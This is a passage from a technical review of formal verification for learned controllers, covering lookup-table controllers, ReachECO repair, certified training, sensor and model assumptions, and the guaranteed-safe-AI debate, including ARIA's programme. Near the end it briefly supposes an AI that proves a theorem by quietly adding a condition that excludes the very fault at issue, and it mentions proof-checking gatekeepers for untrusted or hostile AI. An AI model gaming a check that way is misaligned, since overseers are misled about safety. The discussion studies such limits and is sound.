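The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed as well as the networks on three simple tasks. One was a version of the video game Pong in which a paddle must stop a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. The tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, so a standard solver could check this. The solver found a case where the paddle missed, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. This changed the plant instead of the controller, which is seldom possible with a real machine. Their safety check for a cart balancing a pole covered only ten time steps and used a linear approximation of the motion.

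VIPER's trees are also larger than their performance requires, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot follow a deep tree's calculations themselves. It also lists VIPER among methods that work only with discrete actions, such as left, right or stay, but Kresse and Lampert (2025) say in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* that VIPER scales at least to HalfCheetah, a simulated running task with continuous actions.

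Other researchers have learned controllers as short programs. According to Bastani and colleagues, an early method of this kind did worse than networks even at balancing a pole. Kresse and Lampert describe a later method that repeatedly converts a learned controller into symbolic form, so training does not adjust the symbolic controller directly.

### Controllers made of lookup tables

Kresse and Lampert train a controller that is already a digital circuit. Its calculation has three stages.

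The circuit first compares each input with a list of thresholds and records a 1 for every threshold reached. With thresholds at every metre from 1 to 9, a distance of 3.4 metres becomes 111000000. Two layers of small lookup tables then process these bits. Each table reads six bits and returns one, so it stores 64 answers. The circuit then counts the ones in the output and looks up the action for that count. The robot's table is simple enough to need no middle layers, because the number of ones in 111000000 is already the right speed.

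Training sets the contents of the lookup tables, the connections between them and the scale of the actions. A lookup table has no slope for the training algorithm to follow, so training uses estimated slopes, which the finished controller does not need.

This design avoids several problems of ordinary networks. The count has a limited range, so engineers can calculate and store every action in advance, even if the formula includes tanh. They can also build input scaling into the thresholds. If the robot's network expects x = (p − 50)/50, the test x ≥ −0.94 becomes p ≥ 3, so the program has no separate conversion step to omit. A proof should use the final thresholds, because converting them to a sensor's whole-number units may shift them slightly. The software that lays out the circuit on a chip remains in the trusted base.

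Exactness alone does not make verification easy. A Boolean circuit can encode the same logic puzzles as a ReLU network, so some properties of a large circuit may still be too hard to verify.

Kresse and Lampert compared their controllers with ordinary networks and with quantised networks that use two or three bits per number. The table gives the median score of ten trained controllers on each of five simulated movement tasks.

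| Task | Ordinary network | Quantised network | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

The lookup tables matched the ordinary networks on every task except HalfCheetah, where they learned to run but more slowly. These results come from one training algorithm, and two others gave more mixed results. The circuits take two or three clock cycles per action, or 20 to 30 billionths of a second, excluding the conversion of sensor readings and the final lookup.

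The connections also make it possible to tell, without a verifier, that some inputs cannot affect the action. On Humanoid, an average of 101 of the 376 inputs were not connected to the circuit. Kresse and Lampert tested the controllers' performance on these tasks but did not prove that any of them was safe.

### Repairing a controller that fails

Suppose training had put a speed of 5 in the robot's row for 4 up to 5 metres. The check would fail only for that row, and changing the 5 to a 4 would fix it without changing the speed at any other distance. Retraining an ordinary network to fix the same fault could change its speeds at other distances and create new faults.

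Fixing a row that fails sometimes requires changing a different row. For example, the table might tell the earlier robot with momentum to keep its speed when it is 12 metres from the wall and moving at a speed of 8. One second later the robot is 4 metres away, and even the hardest braking can't stop it before the wall. The repair has to change the row for 12 metres so that the robot brakes there.

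Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automate this search with a method called ReachECO. "ECO" stands for engineering change order, the chip industry's term for a small correction to an existing circuit. The input thresholds divide the possible states into boxes, called policy cells, and the controller takes the same action throughout each cell. ReachECO works as follows:

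1. Run a reachability analysis from the permitted starting states.
2. If the machine could enter an unsafe state, try other actions in the cells where this happens. If none is safe, go back one decision and search for actions that keep the machine safe for one decision longer.
3. Record the safe continuations as constraints on the actions in the cells they pass through.
4. Use a constraint solver to choose one action per cell that satisfies all the constraints, while staying close to the original controller.
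5. Repeat the analysis from the earliest decision that the changes could affect.

Reachability analysis is simpler here than for an ordinary network, because the controller's action in each cell is known exactly and only the plant's motion needs approximation. If two constraints require different actions in the same cell, ReachECO goes further back to look for another solution. It also keeps a list of states from which no action can prevent a crash, such as 4 metres at a speed of 8, so later searches can avoid them.

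The repair becomes a small extra circuit. To correct the robot's faulty row, the circuit would add −1 to the count when the distance has reached the 4-metre threshold but not the 5-metre one. Everywhere else it would add 0, leaving the original output unchanged to the last bit.

### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove three results about the method:

- Soundness: if ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the permitted starting states becomes unsafe within the stated number of decisions. If the calculated set stops growing, it is an inductive invariant and the guarantee has no time limit.
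- Termination: with finitely many cells, actions and time steps, ReachECO always finishes, with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown".
- Relative completeness: if some controller with the same cells and actions would pass ReachECO's own safety checks, an exhaustive search finds a certified one.

The termination proof relies on the fact that each failure rules out the current controller, so the method eventually runs out of controllers to try. That could take a very long time. The cruise-control example has 82 × 82 = 6,724 cells with 12 possible actions in each, so the number of possible controllers has more than 7,000 digits.

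Completeness is relative because the calculated sets are larger than the true ones, so a safe controller may exist that the analysis cannot confirm. The search is also not exhaustive in practice, so the guarantee applies only if the search includes the actions that a suitable controller would use and the constraint solver finishes in time.

The soundness theorem assumes that the formulas for the plant's motion cover every possible state. Kresse and colleagues disclose that they used generative AI tools to help derive some of these formulas and write the proofs, and that they reviewed all such work. The proofs are on paper, and no theorem prover has checked them.

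### Three repaired systems

| Task | State variables | Policy cells | Cells changed | Time to repair and verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | 6,724 | About 153 | 19 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking (Docking2D) | 4 | 689 million | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car among obstacles (Car2D) | 4 | 40,000 | 39 | 42 seconds |

On the cruise-control task that Teuber and colleagues used, five lookup-table controllers crashed in 12 to 33 per cent of simulated runs before repair. ReachECO made all five safe for unlimited time from about 96 per cent of the safe starting states in which the gap was under 100 and closing. Their average score rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because crashes carried a large penalty.

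For these repairs, Kresse and colleagues specified only that a collision was unsafe, but also restricted ReachECO's search to full braking, which already suggests the answer. Searching over 11 different actions was feasible only for gaps up to 30. At that size, the search took 163 seconds without a list of hopeless states and 29 seconds with one. When they supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, repairs for gaps up to 100 took about 2 seconds.

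With the same information, retraining ordinary networks until they passed the verifier N³V took about half an hour. Retraining changed the action in 48 per cent of sampled states, compared with 8 per cent for ReachECO, even though the ordinary network was safer to begin with and so needed less repair.

The docking proof covers more than 850 decisions, until the spacecraft is within 35 centimetres of the dock along each axis. One of the three controllers needed no repair. Before its repair, another broke the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated runs from the certified starting region, and the repair nearly doubled the size of the circuit. CORA reached no answer on the competition's docking benchmark, but that benchmark uses a tanh network, so the two results do not show which analysis is stronger.

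The car did not crash in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed at the third decision. Some of the 39 cells that ReachECO changed lie in regions those runs almost never visited. Those regions may contain rare crashes, or the analysis may have been too conservative. In either case, the changes made a proof possible.

### Training towards a specification

Engineers can also keep an ordinary network and train it to satisfy the specification. A compiler such as Vehicle's turns the specification into a loss, a score that training is designed to reduce. For example, v ≤ p can become max(v − p, 0), which is 0 when the specification holds and otherwise equals the amount by which v exceeds p.

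Zero loss on the training examples does not prove that the controller always follows the rule. The robot with b = −0.05 has zero loss at the three distances tested earlier but still hits the wall.

Kresse and colleagues tried a related method, STL-Gym, which derives a reward from a formula about behaviour over time. They turned "the gap is always positive" into a reward based on the smallest gap so far, and used it to continue training a cruise-control network in five separate runs. At every checkpoint, the network still crashed from some difficult starting states, so they did not attempt a proof. This is weak evidence about logic-based training in general, because it covers only one task, chosen by the developers of a competing method.

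Certified training uses the verifier's calculations in the loss. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li et al., 2024) trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function. The method divides the states into boxes, calculates an upper bound on how badly the stability condition could be violated in each box, and trains the network to reduce that bound. It splits boxes that remain unproved and later passes the boxes to the verifier α,β-CROWN as a starting point. Earlier methods trained on individual states where the stability condition failed, which can remove every counterexample anyone can find and still leave the network's bounds too loose for a verifier to prove stability.

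For a simulated quadrotor, this cut verification time from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and made the proved region 16 times larger. In a harder version, where the controller has to estimate the state from limited observations, verification time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours and the region grew by a factor of 164. The loss also needs a term that rewards a large region, because training could otherwise satisfy the condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

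The final proof is still necessary because training can end with some boxes unproved, and an update that improves one box can break the condition in another that had already passed. Shi and colleagues therefore claim a guarantee only if α,β-CROWN verifies the finished network.

Harapanahalli and colleagues train controllers with a loss that includes a guaranteed bound for the whole region, so a value of zero or less proves contraction. For their quadrotor, the calculation checks 1,024 extreme cases instead of more than 10³⁰. The proof applies only to the weights used in that calculation, so changing them requires a new proof.

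### The cost of exactness

Kresse and Lampert found that five thresholds per input could harm performance, while 63 were enough on every task except HalfCheetah. There, a much larger controller with 255 thresholds per input and 16,384 lookup tables in each layer raised the median score from 7,500 to more than 10,300, close to the quantised network's. It has about 32,000 lookup tables, three times as many as fit on the small chip they used for the other circuits. Training also took up to three times as long as for an ordinary network on most tasks, and nearly eight times as long for the largest Humanoid controller.

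The number of policy cells grows much faster than the circuit. With 63 thresholds for each of its 376 inputs, Humanoid has 64³⁷⁶ cells. Reachability analysis only needs to examine the cells the machine might enter, but when the controller has many inputs, even a small set of states can overlap a huge number of cells. ReachECO's three examples have at most four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to more variables the most important remaining challenge.

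## What do the proofs assume about the physical world, and how far can they reach?

Every closed-loop proof makes assumptions about the physical world, and making the controller more exact doesn't make those assumptions true. For example, a lookup-table controller runs exactly as its verifier analysed it, but the car it drives only approximately follows the verifier's equations.

### Five crashes that contradict no theorem

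Suppose the robot with w = 0.9 has a complete chain of proofs, from the requirement p ≥ 0 down to its machine code, but its distance sensor reads half a metre too high. When the robot is 4 metres from the wall, the sensor reads 4.5, so the network sets a speed of 4.05 and the robot ends up 5 centimetres past the wall. Every theorem is still true. The speed is less than the distance the network received, the machine code does what its source does with a reading of 4.5, and the closed-loop theorem doesn't cover this run because it applies only when the reading equals the true distance.

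Sensor accuracy is one of five assumptions that no translation proof removes. Each can fail for a robot 4 metres from the wall:

| Assumption | What happens instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The plant model is right | On a slope, the robot moves 20% further than commanded | 0.32 m past the wall |
| The sensor is accurate | It reads 0.5 m too high | 0.05 m past the wall |
| Decisions come on time | The next one is 0.3 seconds late | 0.68 m past the wall |
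| The hardware works | One bit flips in memory and turns the weight 0.9 into 1.8 | 3.2 m past the wall |
| The specification says what people wanted | A low box stands 2 m from the wall, below the sensor's beam | The robot hits the box, and p ≥ 0 stays true |

The robot uses only nine tenths of the remaining distance, so it can tolerate errors of up to about 11 per cent in its motion or timing. It has no such margin for sensor error. The sensor still reads 0.5 metres when the robot is at the wall, so the robot keeps driving at 0.45 metres per second and eventually crashes from every starting distance.

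Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. It guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but it did not guarantee a successful landing or rule out a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

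### Working backwards from a crash

An engineer can include a sensor's error in the proof. The game-based method of Teuber and colleagues does this with a control envelope, which someone must find first. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) needs no envelope because it calculates backwards from the unsafe states.

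Their method gives every state a value, which is the smallest safety margin that the worst permitted errors could cause within a time limit. For the robot, the margin is its distance from the wall, so with no decisions left the value is V₀(p) = p. With k decisions left, Vₖ(p) is the smaller of two numbers:

- the present margin, p;
- the lowest value of Vₖ₋₁(p − π(p + e)) for any sensor error e between −0.5 and 0.5.

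Here π(p + e) is the speed the controller chooses for the faulty reading. The robot is safe for k decisions if Vₖ(p) is not negative.

The worst error is always +0.5. Every distance below 4.5 metres is unsafe with one decision left, and every distance below 13.5 metres is unsafe with two, because a robot at 13.4 metres moves 9 metres and arrives at 4.4. Each further decision adds 9 metres to that limit. If the program first subtracts 0.5 from every reading, the distance it uses never exceeds the true one, and the unsafe region disappears.

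For continuous motion, the repeated step becomes a differential equation, which a computer solves on a grid of states. At each grid point, the solver must find the error that lowers the value fastest. For a simple controller, it can do this exactly. For a network, α,β-CROWN bounds the commands the network could give for any reading within the error limit, and the solver uses the worst command in that range. The result is therefore conservative and may count some safe states as unsafe.

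Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV on a simulated rover that steers around one obstacle. The network had two layers of 128 ReLU units, and its position readings could be wrong by half a metre in each direction. NNV's unsafe regions were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the new method's, and the gap widened as the analysis covered more time. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the new method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor. Lin and colleagues chose the test and NNV's settings, so other problems may show a smaller difference.

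In another experiment the rover drives at night, and the limit on its position error grows by 10 centimetres a second in each direction until the rover switches on its headlights. The method calculates how long the rover can safely drive without them. Lin and colleagues also tested the controller that the network had learned to imitate, running 10,000 random simulations from every grid state. The simulations missed many states that the backward calculation had found unsafe.

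The grid limits the method to systems with few state variables. Three variables with 101 points each make about a million grid points, but the ten-variable quadrotor from the contraction study would need more than 10²⁰ at the same resolution. The grid also gives values only at its points, so the guarantee relies on the solver being accurate between them.

### A camera on a runway

Lin and colleagues also verified an aircraft that taxis by camera. A network looks at pictures from a camera on the wing and estimates two numbers: the distance from the runway's centreline, y, and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline, θ. A short formula then sets the rate of turn:

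u = tan(−0.013·y − 0.44·θ).

The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. The proof replaces the camera and the network with the assumption that each estimate equals the true value plus an error within a fixed bound. It allows that error to be as harmful as possible at every moment.

The bounds are based on the network's recorded errors on test pictures from X-Plane, a flight simulator. The aircraft is safe with bounds wide enough to cover 99.68 per cent of those errors. At 99.7 per cent, the original formula is unsafe, although some other choices of the two constants still work.

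A camera error can leave the aircraft off the centreline, because the aircraft stops turning when the formula's two terms cancel. If the network misjudges the heading by a constant 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the terms cancel when the aircraft points straight down the runway but is 0.44 × 0.1 / 0.013 ≈ 3.4 metres to one side. A larger constant for θ increases this offset, while too large a constant for y makes the aircraft overcorrect.

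The proof assumes worst-case errors at every moment, which is much harsher than real taxiing. But about one test picture in 300 still falls outside the proved bounds, and bad pictures probably come in runs, since glare that spoils one is likely to spoil the next. The result also depends on the rarest errors, which a test set measures least reliably. The measured errors all came from simulated pictures, and rain on a real lens could produce larger ones.

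### Why no formula defines a pedestrian

This approach works on the runway because the right answer is a distance and an angle, which the simulator provides exactly. Nobody can measure a pedestrian detector's error in the same way, because whether a pedestrian is present depends on what stood in front of the camera. A person at a bus stop and a life-size photograph of that person on the side of a bus can produce the same pixels. Any formula that takes only pixels must give the same answer for both scenes, so it is wrong about one of them.

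Even with such cases set aside, the formula would have to accept people in any clothing or posture, including those half hidden behind a car. Engineers could use a second, larger network as the definition, but then a proof would show only that the two networks give the same outputs, and the second network's mistakes would become part of the specification.

A bound on the error doesn't solve this problem either, because a missed pedestrian, like an obstacle that a distance sensor misses, is an error with no fixed limit. Lin and colleagues leave richer camera models, including networks that generate the picture for each state, to future work. Such a network would become part of the trusted base, as would the scene renderer that Seshia and colleagues suggest.

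### From controllers to AI in general

Some researchers want to extend proofs of this kind to AI systems in general. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any task as well as a human expert. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework, guaranteed safe AI, whose three components the robot's proof already has. One example in this debate is a machine that makes DNA to order.

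| Component | For the robot | For a DNA synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| World model: how the system affects the world | Next distance = p − v | How a DNA sequence affects people |
| Safety specification: which effects are acceptable | p ≥ 0 | The risk of harm stays below a set bound |
| Verifier: produces a proof that others can check | Proves v ≤ p | Proves the bound for each sequence |

The best argument for the idea is that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro describes an untrusted AI that delivers a design with a proof that it meets its goals. A small trusted program checks the proof, so people can use the design without trusting the AI. Certificates from network verifiers work the same way. No method can verify every possible program, but Omohundro argues that engineers don't need one because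 they can design systems so that proofs are possible.

Tegmark gives a small demonstration in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark concludes that the law should ban AGI without quantitative safety bounds, as it bans medicines without them. The example shows that a learned algorithm can sometimes be turned into code that can be proved correct, but addition has an agreed definition, and the example doesn't show what to prove when the desired behavior has none.

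### Can anyone write the model?

Dickson mainly objects that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has an accurate enough symbolic model of the relevant parts of the world. Self-driving cars use formal methods, but none comes with a proof that it will not crash. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of 2 billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model also needs initial data, and Google's map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point, and compares the biology required to a thousand years of progress.

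Omohundro replies that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have tested models built on them. Others in the discussion disagree about whether anyone could predict how water freezes from those laws alone. This dispute matters less for controllers than it may seem, because standard physics explains the slope, the late decision and the misread distance involved in the failures in the robot's table. The engineers' problem is knowing which failures will occur and how large they will be.

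A commenter on Dickson's post objects that it attacks a stronger claim than the proposals make. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine can compare each order with a list of banned sequences without simulating a human body. The objection seems right, but the guarantee covers only the list, so a new pathogen would pass the check.

The specification may be a bigger obstacle than the model. Another commenter, who favours programs that carry proofs, points out that a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is far harder to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. The first property concerns the program's own commands, while the second would require describing every way the rest of the world could be harmed.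 That is difficult even when the things that could be harmed are computers, whose behaviour is exactly defined.

When a critic presses him on this, Omohundro describes the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure against attack by AI. For example, engineers would prove that hardware does not leak cryptographic keys. The critic accepts this as a useful supplement to making AI systems themselves safe, but notes that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem. The two sides are by then fairly close, since both expect proofs to work for devices with a defined interface and neither has a way to specify harmlessness in general.

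Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. A buyer cannot compare every transistor with the design, and the user of an online chatbot cannot inspect the machine at all. A manufacturer that installs its own controller has an easier task because it can compare the installed file with the verified one, but it still has to trust the chip.

### ARIA's change of course

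The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, its first director, hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs.

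The programme has since changed direction twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part because general AI models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs. In 2026 ARIA dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the revised plan by the new director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

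ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include the code on millions of Android devices. The first-round projects on physical systems will run to completion. A further call, with a cut-off on 31 October 2026, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

ARIA's stated reasons for this shift are that AI advanced faster than expected and that the need in cybersecurity is more urgent. Dalrymple adds that results come sooner in information technology. The shift looks like a retreat to the area where Dickson expects proofs to succeed, but ARIA doesn't give that as a reason. Because of the shift, the programme hasn't tested whether its approach works on a large scale for physical systems. Ammann still lists physical systems as a later goal, including a controller with a run-time monitor and a backup.

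### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs have always taken a lot of labour, as CompCert's did. AI could sharply reduce that labour, and it is safe to try because a prover's kernel rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. Dalrymple notes that proofs are also a good exercise for training AI models, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests.

The kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the right one. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to prove that the robot is safe with its faulty sensor, and the AI adds the condition "if no reading exceeds the true distance". The proof is valid, so the kernel accepts it, but the condition excludes the fault the engineer was worried about. An added condition like this would be harder to notice in a long specification than in a one-line theorem, and some Vehicle specifications run to 300 lines.

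Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people review them, for example by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. It also requires teams in its cybersecurity call to state their assumptions alongside their machine-checked proofs. These are a funder's expectations, and there still seem to be few measurements of AI-written proofs about controllers. The revised plan's example of AI progress is a model that rebuilt a 16,000-line software package, which would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, but this was programming without proofs.

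Kresse and colleagues wrote ReachECO's proofs and motion formulas with some help from AI tools. A theorem prover could check the proofs and confirm that the formulas follow from the plants' equations, but it could not check that a real car obeys those equations.

If proofs took less work to produce, engineers could still weaken some of the assumptions. They could redo the proof after every retraining, or extend it to cover steeper slopes and later decisions. For the taxiing aircraft, they could look for a controller that tolerates larger camera errors, but they would need pictures from real runways to find out how large those errors get.
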